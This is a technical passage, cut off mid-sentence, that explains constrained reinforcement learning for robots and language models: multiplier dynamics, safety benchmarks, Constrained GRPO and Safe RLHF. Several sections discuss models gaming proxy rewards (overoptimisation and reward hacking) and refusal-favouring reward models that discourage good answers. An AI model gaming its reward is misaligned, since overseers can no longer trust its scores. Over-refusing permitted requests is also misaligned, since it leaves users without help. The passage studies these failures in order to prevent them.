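Squaring and adding gives $u_{t+1}^2 + v_{t+1}^2 = (1+\alpha^2)(u_t^2 + v_t^2)$, so the pair spirals outwards. With $\alpha = 0.1$, its distance from the solution grows by 64% in 100 steps, unless $x$ hits 0 or 1 first. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, derive the same outward spiral for a broader class of problems. If the multiplier responds to the new value of $x$ instead of the old one, the orbit neither grows nor shrinks.

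Szepesvári argues that the multiplier should move faster than the policy. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the maximum of $L$ over $\lambda$ at a given $x$. The constrained solution minimises $\Phi$. By Danskin's theorem, the slope of $\Phi$ equals the slope of $L$ with the multiplier held at its maximising value. The policy therefore moves downhill on $\Phi$ if it takes small steps while the multiplier stays close to that value. If the policy moves faster instead, it has time to minimise $L$ for each multiplier, which takes it to $x = 0$ for any $\lambda$ below 1 and $x = 1$ for any $\lambda$ above 1.

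In Szepesvári's simulations, $x$ converged to $1/2$ when the step sizes at update $k$ were $1/k$ for the policy and $1/\sqrt{k}$ for the multiplier. With the step sizes swapped, the multiplier converged but $x$ kept swinging between its extremes. According to Szepesvári, nearly all papers that use two speeds for constrained problems update the multiplier more slowly, as in the swapped version.

The argument is suggestive but incomplete. Danskin's theorem requires a finite best reply, but here the best reply to any violation is an infinite multiplier. Szepesvári acknowledges this and had not seen a full analysis of the method. He found it worrying that the method converged slowly even in this tiny example. A multiplier that updates quickly also reacts strongly to noisy cost estimates. Achiam found that a high learning rate made the multiplier oscillate wildly and lowered the return.

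### Damping the oscillation

One remedy is the averaging described earlier, which requires storing the old policies and drawing one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, also object that this can be unsafe, because the guarantee covers only the average over the draw and the policy drawn may violate the constraints badly. If $x$ had spent half of training at 0 and half at 1, half of the draws would produce an agent that never takes the required action. In practice, designers usually deploy the last policy and give up the guarantee.

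Lu and colleagues instead use the augmented Lagrangian, a classical method that adds a quadratic penalty for violations. In Szepesvári's problem, the agent would minimise

$$x + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\max\left(0,\ \tfrac12 - x + \tfrac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)^2$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best reply is now $x = \tfrac12 + (\lambda - 1)/\beta$, which changes smoothly with the multiplier and equals $1/2$ at $\lambda = 1$. With $\beta = 4$ and their update rule, the multiplier goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75 and on towards 1, while $x$ goes from 0.25 to 0.375 to 0.4375 and on towards $1/2$.

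The method's last policy provably comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and of every limit. For problems small enough to list every state and action, the guarantee needs a number of gradient evaluations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving the error could take 64 times as many. On simulated robots, the method performed about as well as existing methods, so its main advantage so far is the guarantee.

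Proportional-integral (PI) control works in a similar way to the quadratic penalty. The slope of the penalty puts a weight of $\lambda + \beta(\tfrac12 - x)$ on the constraint, as long as that weight is positive. The first term reflects past violations and the second reflects the present one. A PI controller adds the same two terms. Ramirez and colleagues therefore treat the two methods as equivalent and recommend either when plain updates oscillate.

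Achiam's thesis tests PID control, which adds a term for how fast the cost is changing. The proportional term damped oscillations in both cost and return on a four-legged robot, and the derivative term could prevent the cost from overshooting its limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalises this approach with a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The extra terms have their own settings, which bring back some of the tuning that multipliers were supposed to avoid.

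The optimistic method of Li and colleagues updates each variable using an estimate of the next gradient. In its simplest form, the estimate is twice the present gradient minus the previous one. If the gradient is shrinking, the step is smaller than usual, so the variable starts to slow before it overshoots. Applied to both variables in Szepesvári's problem with $\alpha = 0.1$, this rule reduces the distance from the solution by about 40% in 100 steps, whereas plain updates increase it by 64%.

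Li and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the solution at a geometric rate. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, a policy that meets every limit with room to spare, and a penalty for moving away from a starting policy that gives every possible answer some probability. The penalty also makes the best policy unique for each multiplier, which rules out ties like the delivery robot's. For neural networks, they prove only that training approaches a neighbourhood of the solution whose size depends on estimation and approximation errors.

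Li and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to be helpful under a safety constraint. The optimistic method met the constraint, while plain updates ended with worse safety. They deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make plain updates unstable, so the experiment shows that the optimistic method tolerates poor settings, but not that carefully tuned plain updates would have failed.

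### Constrained policy optimisation and Safety Gym

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) drops the running multiplier. At each update it considers only small changes to the policy, predicts how each would affect reward and cost, and picks the most rewarding change that it predicts will stay within the limit. This amounts to recalculating the penalty weight from scratch every time. Achiam, who co-developed CPO, describes it as the first algorithm for constrained deep reinforcement learning that guarantees near-satisfaction of the constraints at every update.

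Safety Gym, OpenAI's 2019 benchmark, tested that promise on harder tasks. Its 18 constrained environments combine three simulated robots (a simple point, a wheeled car and the four-legged Doggo), three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two densities of hazards. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe path. Ray and colleagues measured three quantities relative to PPO trained without constraints:

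- the return of the final policy;
- its violation, meaning the number of unsafe steps per episode above the limit of 25;
- the cost rate, meaning the share of steps that were unsafe over the whole of training.

They also tested trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an older relative of PPO that CPO extends. The averages over all 18 environments were:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
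|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

If unconstrained PPO had 125 unsafe steps per episode, 100 over the limit, then at these ratios PPO with a multiplier would have about 28 and CPO about 84. CPO did much worse than simple multipliers even though its update rule has a theoretical guarantee and multipliers have no such guarantee for neural networks. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors, and note that the result contradicts the original CPO experiments.

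Agents trained with multipliers met the limit but earned much less reward. On Doggo, PPO with a multiplier earned a normalised return of 0.00 and TRPO with a multiplier earned 0.05, although unconstrained PPO learned to walk and do the tasks. A robot that barely moves can meet a limit on unsafe steps, so compliance is informative only alongside the return. Ray and colleagues used three training runs per environment and tuned the settings by hand, and they caution that the figures don't show the best each method could do.

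### Benchmarks in 2026

Later benchmarks use far more data. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) train each agent for 500 million steps, compared with 10 million for the simpler robots in Safety Gym. They report ten runs per method and call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. The eight tasks include keeping a humanoid below a speed limit and making a spider-like robot hold some legs off the ground.

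Tomilin and colleagues compare seven ways of handling cost: a fixed penalty, a plain multiplier, a PID-controlled multiplier, the remaining-budget method of Sootla and colleagues, a penalty that rises after violations, restricted updates in the style of CPO, and a method that alternates between improving reward and reducing cost. No method was best across all tasks. They say that learning safe behaviour from camera images remains largely unsolved.

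The benchmark's formal definition requires the limit to hold from every starting state, but the test averages over episodes. An agent could therefore pass while exceeding the limit from some starting states, as happened with Sootla and colleagues' double pendulum.

Some recent results are much better than those of 2019. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports violation rates below 0.5% on goal-reaching tasks with a car and with Doggo, a four-legged robot, with returns close to those of the best competing methods. On a racing-car task, its method had a lower violation rate than two close competitors but also a lower return. So current methods can train some four-legged robots to do a task safely, but the reward they give up depends on the task.

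### Violations during training

A final policy that meets the limit may have a long record of violations behind it, partly because multipliers usually start at zero.

Ray and colleagues included the cost rate in their benchmark for this reason. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, a cost rate of at most 0.025 means that the average training episode met the limit. In their experiments, multipliers reduced the cost rate by about three quarters. They acknowledge that an agent that swings between very safe and very dangerous policies can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

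Ray and colleagues also explain that the rate is hard to reduce further because standard algorithms that discard old experience have to keep encountering unsafe events to keep learning about them. They therefore recommend algorithms that store past experience or learn a model of the environment.

The cone-constrained method's violation rate fell quickly and stayed low in the goal-reaching tasks with the point robot and the car. With Doggo and the racing car, the rate became low only towards the end of training. Such a delay matters a great deal for a robot that learns among people, but little in a simulator, where accidents do no harm.

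### When normalisation changes the weights

Many developers of language models use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model generates a group of answers. Training scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, measures how far above or below average the answer was, and training makes answers with high advantages more likely. PPO instead compares each answer with a prediction from a second network, the critic, which takes a lot of compute to train.

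Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, adapt GRPO to average bounds. Their costs are indicators, as in the earlier work of Roy and colleagues, so each limit is a rate of undesirable behaviour. They found that the order of two simple operations matters. One can add up the signals and then normalise the sum:

$$A = \frac{S - \bar S}{\sigma_S}, \qquad S = \lambda_R R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$$

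Or one can normalise each signal and then add:

$$A = \lambda_R\,\frac{R - \bar R}{\sigma_R} - \sum_k \lambda_k\,\frac{C_k - \bar C_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $R$ is the task reward, $C_k$ is a cost, bars mark group averages and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation within the group. Constrained GRPO uses the second formula. Writing the first formula in terms of normalised signals gives signal $k$ an effective weight of $\lambda_k \sigma_k / \sigma_S$, where $\sigma_S$ depends on every multiplier.

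For example, suppose a driving model's task reward, collision cost and lane-departure cost are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With every weight at 1, $\sigma_S = \sqrt{0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04} = 0.7$. If training then triples the lane multiplier, $\sigma_S$ rises to $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.09 + 0.36} = 0.9$.

| Method | Lane multiplier | Task | Collisions | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
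| Add, then normalise | 1 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Add, then normalise | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Normalise, then add | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normalise, then add | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

When the sum comes first, tripling the lane multiplier raises the lane's effective weight by a factor of only 2.3. It also cuts the effective weight on collisions by 22%, even though the collision multiplier is unchanged.

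Within this group, the task still counts twice as much as collisions, because both lost the same proportion of their weight. But for a prompt where no answer leaves the lane, the lane multiplier has no effect and collisions keep a weight of 0.45. After the tripling, training therefore penalises collisions less on prompts where lane departures also occur than on prompts where they don't.

The same formula distorts the weights more severely when the answers in a group differ only in one cost. Then $\sigma_S = \lambda_k \sigma_k$, so that cost has an effective weight of 1, however small its multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.01, for example, the weight is still 1, whereas the second formula would make it 0.01.

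Constrained GRPO doesn't remove all interaction. Girgis and colleagues make the weights on the reward and the costs add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others under either formula. They also acknowledge that normalising each signal doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. A settled multiplier therefore no longer shows how much extra task reward a looser limit would earn. The limits still mean the same thing, because the multiplier updates still compare the actual violation rate with the limit.

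### Constrained GRPO on a grid and on the road

The gridworld had 100 squares, a fifth of them lava. The agent had to reach a goal while spending at most 1% of its time on lava and at most 1% with a nearly empty battery. Over five runs, adding before normalising drove both rates almost to zero early in training and kept them there, even though the learned multipliers were small. Normalising first let both rates rise towards their limits and made training steadier. In related tests, it also reached the goal more often. Under the formula, small multipliers can have large effective weights, which explains the excessive caution when adding first.

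The same thing happened with fixed weights. When summing came before normalisation, a lava weight of 0.01, the smallest nonzero weight that Girgis and colleagues tried, was enough to reduce lava visits almost to the minimum. Visits declined gradually as the weight rose when normalisation came first.

Two other methods deal with this problem without constraints. MO-GRPO (Ichihara and colleagues, 2025) normalises each reward separately so that high-variance rewards don't dominate the rest, which is meant to reduce reward hacking. GDPO (Liu and colleagues, 2026) also normalises rewards before adding them. Liu and colleagues stress how hard it is to choose weights that reflect the intended priorities, and suggest making some rewards count only once another score reaches a threshold. Both methods make the effect of a fixed weight more predictable, but someone still has to choose the weight.

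For the driving experiment, Girgis and colleagues started with a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned from human driving. They then trained it to make progress and drive comfortably while meeting three requirements in 99% of scenes: cause no collision, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction. The table shows results on real test scenes that were harder than usual. Any scene with a violation gets an overall score of zero.

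| Training | No collision | On drivable area | Right direction | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.651 |
| GRPO on the overall score | 89.7% | 80.0% | 94.7% | 0.612 |
| Equal fixed weights, add first | 89.1% | 62.5% | 87.6% | 0.445 |
| Equal fixed weights, normalise first | 90.8% | 66.1% | 90.0% | 0.490 |
| Informed fixed weights, normalise first | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 0.623 |
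| Multipliers, add first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.743 |
| Multipliers, normalise first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.774 |
| PPO with multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.737 |

Every version with fixed weights drove worse than the model had before reinforcement learning, because it made more progress but drove less safely. Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of weights, so a longer search might have found better ones. Training directly on the overall score, a nonlinear rule applied to each run, also failed, probably because a score of zero after any violation gives the model little to learn from. It did worse than multipliers even on that score.

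The order of summing and normalisation mattered less than the use of multipliers, but its effect was clear during training. When summing came first, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1, yet the model never reached the required 99% compliance and kept increasing its progress. When normalisation came first, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. At around 2,500 steps, collisions became more frequent and their multiplier rose sharply in response.

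PPO with multipliers did better than Constrained GRPO on collisions and direction. It also scored higher overall, 0.536 to 0.516, on a further set of synthetic scenes, where the car started from a bad position. But it needed a second network of 3 billion parameters to predict returns, so part of the advantage of Constrained GRPO is that it doesn't need one.

### Limits on new data

None of these driving models met all three limits on the test scenes. PPO with multipliers met the limit on driving direction, and the others met none. A multiplier responds to violations in the training data, so it cannot correct violations that appear only outside that data.

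The experiment on school mathematics problems separates the two kinds of compliance more clearly. Girgis and colleagues rewarded language models for short answers, subject to minimum rates of correct answers, correct formatting and valid integers. They set the correctness requirement according to the size of the model, since a limit that a small model can't reach may stall progress on everything else. All the constrained models met their limits on the training problems. On the test problems, the rates of correct answers were:

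| Parameters | Required in training | Constrained GRPO | Multipliers, add first | PPO with multipliers | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 71.2% | 64.0% | 60.4% | 62.9% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 80.2% | 75.1% | 64.2% | 77.0% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 88.7% | 73.1% | 89.1% | 76.8% |

The difference between training and test results is large compared with the errors allowed, though Girgis and colleagues call it a small shift. With Constrained GRPO, the 3-billion-parameter model got 19.8% of problems wrong against a limit of 10%, and the 7-billion-parameter model got 11.3% wrong against a limit of 5%. Formatting and integer validity were much better, at about 99% or more for both models.

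GDPO had no correctness requirement, and its fixed weights seem to have favoured short answers. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained with GDPO averaged 127 tokens per answer, compared with 257 for the model trained with Constrained GRPO. Other weights might have produced longer and more accurate answers, so the comparison shows the benefit of stating a required rate of correct answers more than any weakness in GDPO's normalisation.

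Ramirez and colleagues point out that fixed weights don't protect against this gap either, and they know of few methods that target it directly. A designer who needs 90% correct answers in use can set a stricter limit in training, or update the multipliers on problems that the policy doesn't train on. However, a margin that is large enough for one model may be too small for the next.

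## What happens when a reward, a cost or a limit is wrong

A policy can meet its limit everywhere and still do harm if the designer measured the wrong quantity or set the wrong limit. Critics therefore say that constraints only move the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an agent to do what its user intends. Ray and colleagues raise this objection themselves. A constrained problem needs both a reward and a cost, and a designer who can get the reward wrong can also get the cost wrong.

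They reply that constraints are compatible with methods that learn rewards from human data, because the same methods can learn costs. They also conjecture that agents will meet safety requirements more robustly if the costs are separate. This doesn't answer the objection, because a learned cost can be wrong too.

Constraints make safety depend on fewer parts of the specification. The costs and limits alone determine which policies are feasible, so a mistake in the task reward cannot make a dangerous policy acceptable, whereas under a weighted sum it can. Mistakes in the costs and limits still matter.

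### A task reward on the wrong scale

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot sets the weight on damage to 8, and a programming error then multiplies every task reward by ten.

| Task rewards | Fast | Medium | Slow | Choice at a weight of 8 | Choice under a limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 2 | 4 | Always slow | Half fast, half slow |
| Ten times too large | 92 | 56 | 40 | Always fast | Half fast, half slow |

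The middle columns show each route's weighted score. The error outweighs the penalty, so average damage rises from 0 to 1. With the limit instead of the penalty, the multiplier rises from 6 to 60 and the policy stays the same.

The limit protects against excess damage, but not against poor performance on the task. If the designer mistakenly records the medium route's reward as 8 instead of 6, a robot with a limit of 0.5 always takes the medium route. It earns 6 when it could have earned 7, but its average damage is still 0.5.

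Training can also take longer to meet the limit. In the earlier example, the multiplier rose by 0.2 with every fast delivery, and the robot exceeded its allowance by 15 units before the multiplier reached 6. With rewards ten times too large, the multiplier has to reach 60, and the excess grows to 150 units. Designers can reduce this problem by rescaling rewards to a standard size before training.

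An error in the scale of the cost is more serious. If a faulty sensor records only a tenth of the damage, the fast route's recorded cost is 0.1. The route then satisfies the limit of 0.5 and also scores highest with a weight of 8, so the robot always takes it under either method.

### Harm that the cost does not record

Neither method protects against harm that no signal records. Suppose the slow route crosses a garden and each trip does 2 units of harm to the plants, but the robot's sensors detect only damage indoors. With a limit of 0.5, the robot takes the slow route half of the time and does an average of 1 unit of unrecorded harm per delivery. If a cautious designer tightens the limit to zero, this doubles to 2 units. Raising a penalty weight from 5 to 7 causes an even larger increase, from 0 to 2 units.

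One response is to penalise side effects in general, so that the designer doesn't have to list every kind of harm. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide such a penalty into two parts: a baseline state, and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it. Their own measure asks how much harder it has become to reach other states:

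$$D(s) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x} \max\bigl(0,\ R(b, x) - R(s, x)\bigr)$$

Here $b$ is the baseline and $s$ is the actual state. $R(s,x)$ is 1 if the agent is already in state $x$, falls as $x$ takes more steps to reach, and is 0 if $x$ is out of reach. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so it gets a large penalty. Moving the vase a little makes those states only slightly harder to reach.

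A poor choice of baseline can create bad incentives. If the baseline is the state at the start of the day, a robot incurs a penalty when a worker eats lunch, because nobody can restore the food. The robot then has a reason to stop the worker from eating. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by using the state that would have followed if the robot had done nothing at the latest step. The worker would have eaten lunch anyway, so the robot isn't penalised for it.

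A related method, attainable utility preservation, aims to pursue the main reward while preserving the agent's ability to pursue other rewards, according to *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022). Both methods measure what the agent could still do, which may differ from what people could still do. A robot on tracks could leave a parcel in a doorway and still drive over it, but somebody in a wheelchair would be stuck.

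*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) calls the early results of such penalties promising for some types of side effect, but finds that important challenges remain. The designer must also choose a weight or a limit. The usual argument that limits are easier to interpret is weak here, because few people could say how much lost reachability is acceptable. A practical approach is to start with a limit of zero and loosen it until the robot becomes useful.

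### Weights and thresholds for low-impact agents

Vamplew, Foale, Dazeley and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, treat impact as a separate objective and apply a threshold to it. Their safety signal is based on changes in impact. Let $h(s)$ measure how much state $s$ has been disturbed. If each step's penalty is the increase in $h$, the penalties over an undiscounted run add up to

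$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl[h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\bigr] = h(s_T) - h(s_0)$$

An agent receives a net penalty if it opens a door and leaves it open, but not if it closes the door again. It also receives an ordinary task reward, and a hidden performance score measures what the designer really wanted.

Smith and colleagues reused four of these gridworlds. In Sokoban, the agent has to push a box out of its way without trapping it in a corner. In Doors, it can take a shortcut through doors that it should close behind it. In the two bottle tasks, it may drop the bottles it is carrying, which break in only one task. Smith and colleagues compared an equally weighted sum with a rule that puts safety first up to a threshold. They then multiplied one signal at a time by various factors without changing the weights or the threshold. Each cell shows the average hidden score over 5,000 training episodes, first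 for the sum and then for the threshold rule. Higher scores are better.

| Signals | Sokoban | Doors | Breakable bottles | Unbreakable bottles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −15.0 / 10.8 | −0.5 / 3.9 | 1.5 / 1.8 | 28.8 / 27.1 |
| Task reward × 100 | −15.0 / 10.8 | −0.6 / 3.9 | 1.4 / 1.8 | 28.7 / 27.1 |
| Safety signal × 0.01 | −15.0 / −15.0 | −0.5 / −0.5 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 28.7 / 28.8 |
| Safety signal × 10 | −15.0 / 10.7 | 5.8 / 3.6 | 5.6 / −0.2 | 28.7 / 23.4 |
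| Safety signal × 100 | 10.9 / 10.5 | 4.0 / 2.8 | 6.1 / −0.5 | 27.4 / 14.6 |

Multiplying the task reward by 100 barely affected the threshold rule, as the delivery example suggests. Shrinking the safety signal made the threshold far too loose, so the rule did as badly as the sum in Sokoban and Doors. Enlarging the safety signal made the threshold too strict, which lowered scores in both bottle tasks.

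The last row is also good evidence for weighted sums. Multiplying the safety signal by 100 is the same as giving it a weight of 100, and the sum with that weight did at least as well in all four tasks as the threshold rule did with the original signals. But somebody would have to find that weight. A weight of 10 was better in Doors but too low in Sokoban.

Thresholds caused two further problems. Smith and colleagues report that agents with a threshold sometimes stopped doing anything useful during learning, when the risk of crossing it seemed too high. In the 2021 experiments, noisy value estimates also caused problems, because a tiny error near a threshold can reverse the ranking of two actions. In a weighted sum, the same error changes the score only in proportion to its size.

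Smith and colleagues propose a smooth compromise, which transforms each objective's value $x$ before adding:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{if } x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Another rule gives each further unit of loss more weight and each further unit of gain less. It learned faster than the threshold rule in three of the four tasks, but averaged −10.3 in Sokoban. It has no threshold that could be set wrongly, but it depends on the scale of every signal.

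### A limit that is too loose

If a limit is too loose, an agent may use all of it. A delivery robot whose damage limit rises from 0.5 to 0.8 units will do 0.8 units of damage on average, possibly concentrated in a few disastrous runs.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives an example from language models. A policy chose between two candidate answers to each prompt, and was trained to maximise its safety score while keeping its average helpfulness score at or above −0.6473. Helpfulness rose from −0.8867 to −0.6479 on the training data, almost exactly the required level. Here the designer wanted more of the constrained quantity, but the effect was the same, and helpfulness stopped improving once it reached the limit.

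An agent with a limit on damage can miss chances to reduce damage further for a small loss of reward. Suppose the robot's fast route earns 10 and does one unit of damage, and the building's owner opens a new corridor where it earns 9.9 and does none. If average damage is limited to 0.5 per delivery, the robot still takes the fast route on half of its deliveries, because the mixture earns an average of 9.95. It does an average of half a unit of damage per delivery for an extra 0.05 of reward. Under a weighted sum, any weight on damage above 0.1 would make it always use the corridor.

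The designer can notice this from the multiplier, which settles at 0.1, meaning that a stricter limit would reduce the task reward very little. Another solution is to combine the two methods by subtracting a small penalty from the task reward and keeping the limit. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot always takes the corridor, and the limit still applies if the task reward later turns out to be inflated.

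Small errors in a limit matter less than small errors in a weight, though. Raising the original robot's limit from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.1 units of damage, whereas a slight change in a weight near 6 can switch the robot from one extreme of behaviour to the other.

### Holding a flawed reward at a useful level

Stopping at the limit is useful when a signal is reliable only up to a certain value. Developers often train language models on scores from a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. At first, training improves both the score and the real quality of the answers. Later, the score keeps rising while quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

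Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* to stop each reward at its "proxy point", the level where it ceases to be a good guide. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether its intent matched, such as asking a question or giving information. An average of other measures of the text's quality and diversity stood in for human judgement.

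They first trained models on each reward alone and watched the evaluation score rise and then fall. They then fitted a surface to the results, which gave the best combination of the two rewards. This combination differed from the pair of separate peaks because the rewards were correlated. With these proxy points as thresholds, they compared several ways of training:

| Training problem | Result |
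|---|---|
| Maximise a fixed weighted sum, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | Worse than floors or exact targets |
| Minimise a weighted sum of squared distances from the proxy points | Worse than floors or exact targets |
| Maximise a weighted sum, with each reward at or below its proxy point | Stayed below the points, but training was less stable |
| Drift as little as possible, with each reward at or above its proxy point | Among the best two |
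| Drift as little as possible, with each reward exactly at its proxy point | Best by a small margin at the end |

Setting an upper limit on each reward to prevent overoptimisation did worse than setting a floor. The floor works because the model is trained mainly to stay close to its original behaviour, which gives it no incentive to raise the rewards further than required. The intent reward still drifted above its floor. An exact target prevents this because its multiplier can become negative, which pushes the reward down when it is too high.

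Moskovitz and colleagues gave the fixed weights a fair test by choosing them from ten initial runs for each method, the same number they used to find the proxy points. When they trained three times longer, exact targets held up better than the fixed weights, which they had tuned for the shorter run.

But the thresholds had to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low sped up early progress but lowered the final score, and setting them 10% too high led to overoptimisation. To reduce the number of runs, Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the thresholds during a single run of twice the usual length, using occasional evaluations. This worked well, although they caution that only a small range of thresholds was feasible, so the search may have started near a good answer.

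Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all these methods need some access to the real measure of quality. A designer who could consult that measure constantly would hardly need a proxy, so the approach is most useful when real evaluations are available but expensive.

### Later tests of the idea

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested the approach on Alpaca-7B. A larger reward model, based on Llama 3, stood in for human judgement. They used it to label 30,000 examples and trained three smaller proxy reward models on those labels. The constraint kept the proxy's score near its threshold, but the larger model's score continued to change. They conclude that the proxy's score alone may not be enough to show when overoptimisation begins. They also found that the multipliers made training unstable.

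Many different policies can have the same proxy score, so a model can stay at the threshold while the quality of its answers changes. Dai and colleagues trace much of the problem to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. When comparing pairs of answers, the smaller model agreed with the larger one 75.9% of the time if the answers used only familiar sequences of words, but 58.1% if they did not. Their method directly discourages unfamiliar sequences, and it achieved the highest score from the larger model. Their experiment used a single proxy, so it doesn't test whether constraints are a good way to balance several rewards.

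Other recent work studies how hard to optimise a proxy reward. A common method, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of such methods, true reward inevitably rises and then falls as the proxy is optimised harder. It also presents HedgeTune, an algorithm that searches for the best stopping point.

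Stopping early doesn't always help, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) constructs a model with five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates two rare outputs. Optimising it raises the true reward to about 0.67 and then lowers it, so a well-placed limit would help. Another proxy overrates the most common output, and optimising it lowers the true reward from the start. Even with a method that limited how far the model's outputs could shift, the proxy score reached 0.87 while the true reward fell to 0.04. The largest error was 0.9 for both proxies, so a designer couldn't tell from its size which case applied.

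If the designer can identify how a model is cheating, they can define that cheating as a cost. *IR$^3$* (2026) separates an inferred reward into a clean part and a part that comes from exploiting flaws. It proposes one method that subtracts the exploitative part and another that imposes a hard constraint to suppress it. Both methods depend on separating the two parts correctly.

### A limit that no policy can meet

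If the robot moves to a building where every route does 0.6 units more damage, even the slow route exceeds the limit of 0.5. The multiplier keeps rising, and eventually the penalty for damage outweighs any task reward, so the robot takes the slow route every time.

A robot that may refuse deliveries always has a feasible policy. It can take the slow route on five deliveries in six and refuse the sixth, averaging exactly 0.5 units of damage and a reward of 3.3. With a fixed weight of 8, it would refuse every delivery, because each route's weighted damage exceeds its reward. A limit that is too tight may therefore leave the robot idle rather than produce a violation.

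If no policy meets every limit and the algorithm must still return one, the designer has to specify what the robot should do. The standard constrained problem doesn't determine this, because it doesn't rank infeasible policies. The designer could have the robot do as little damage as possible, rank the limits by importance in case they conflict, or have the robot stop and call a person. Stopping is safe for a delivery robot in a corridor but not for an aircraft in flight.

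Another option is to set a price $\rho$ for each unit of excess damage. This has the same effect as capping the multiplier at $\rho$, because

$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le \rho}\ \lambda\,\bigl(V_c(\pi) - d\bigr) = \rho\,\max\bigl(0,\ V_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

A designer who caps the multiplier just to keep training stable has therefore turned the limit into a penalty, perhaps without realising it. Large enough rewards can outweigh that penalty, as they can with a fixed weight. In the original building, the matching multiplier is 6, so a cap of 10 is high enough to make the robot respect its limit. If the task rewards are ten times too large, the matching multiplier is 60. With the multiplier at its cap, always taking the fast route scores $100 - 10 \times 0.5 = 95$, while the even mixture scores 70, so the robot breaks the limit.

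## What language-model training has shown

Chatbot developers want a model that helps people without doing harm, so avoiding harm is a side objective, like avoiding damage for the delivery robot. Since 2023, several groups have trained language models under limits on harm and reported good results, but few have compared those limits with carefully tuned weights.

### Why a refusal can score well and badly

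Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Most developers assume that for a prompt $x$, people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,y) - r(x,y')]}}$$

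Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The prompt acts as the state and the whole response as a single action.

Developers can also ask people separately which response is more helpful and which is more harmful, and train a model on each set of answers. A refusal then often gets a good harmlessness score and a poor helpfulness score. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models to study this conflict. Those trained only on harmlessness chose the refusal in 99% of test cases where refusing was right, but chose the answer in only 6% of cases where answering was right. Either a limit on such a score or a penalty based on it would discourage many good answers.

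Models trained on both kinds of comparison often did worse than the specialised ones. On average, they got right only 57% of the helpfulness items and 62% of the harmlessness items that at least one specialised model got right. This standard is demanding because one of two models will often be right by chance. The result supports keeping the two signals separate, but a designer can still add them together afterwards.

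### Safe RLHF

The best-known method with a limit is Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) presented in *Safe RLHF* after releasing a first version in 2023. They trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harmfulness, then looked for the policy that solves

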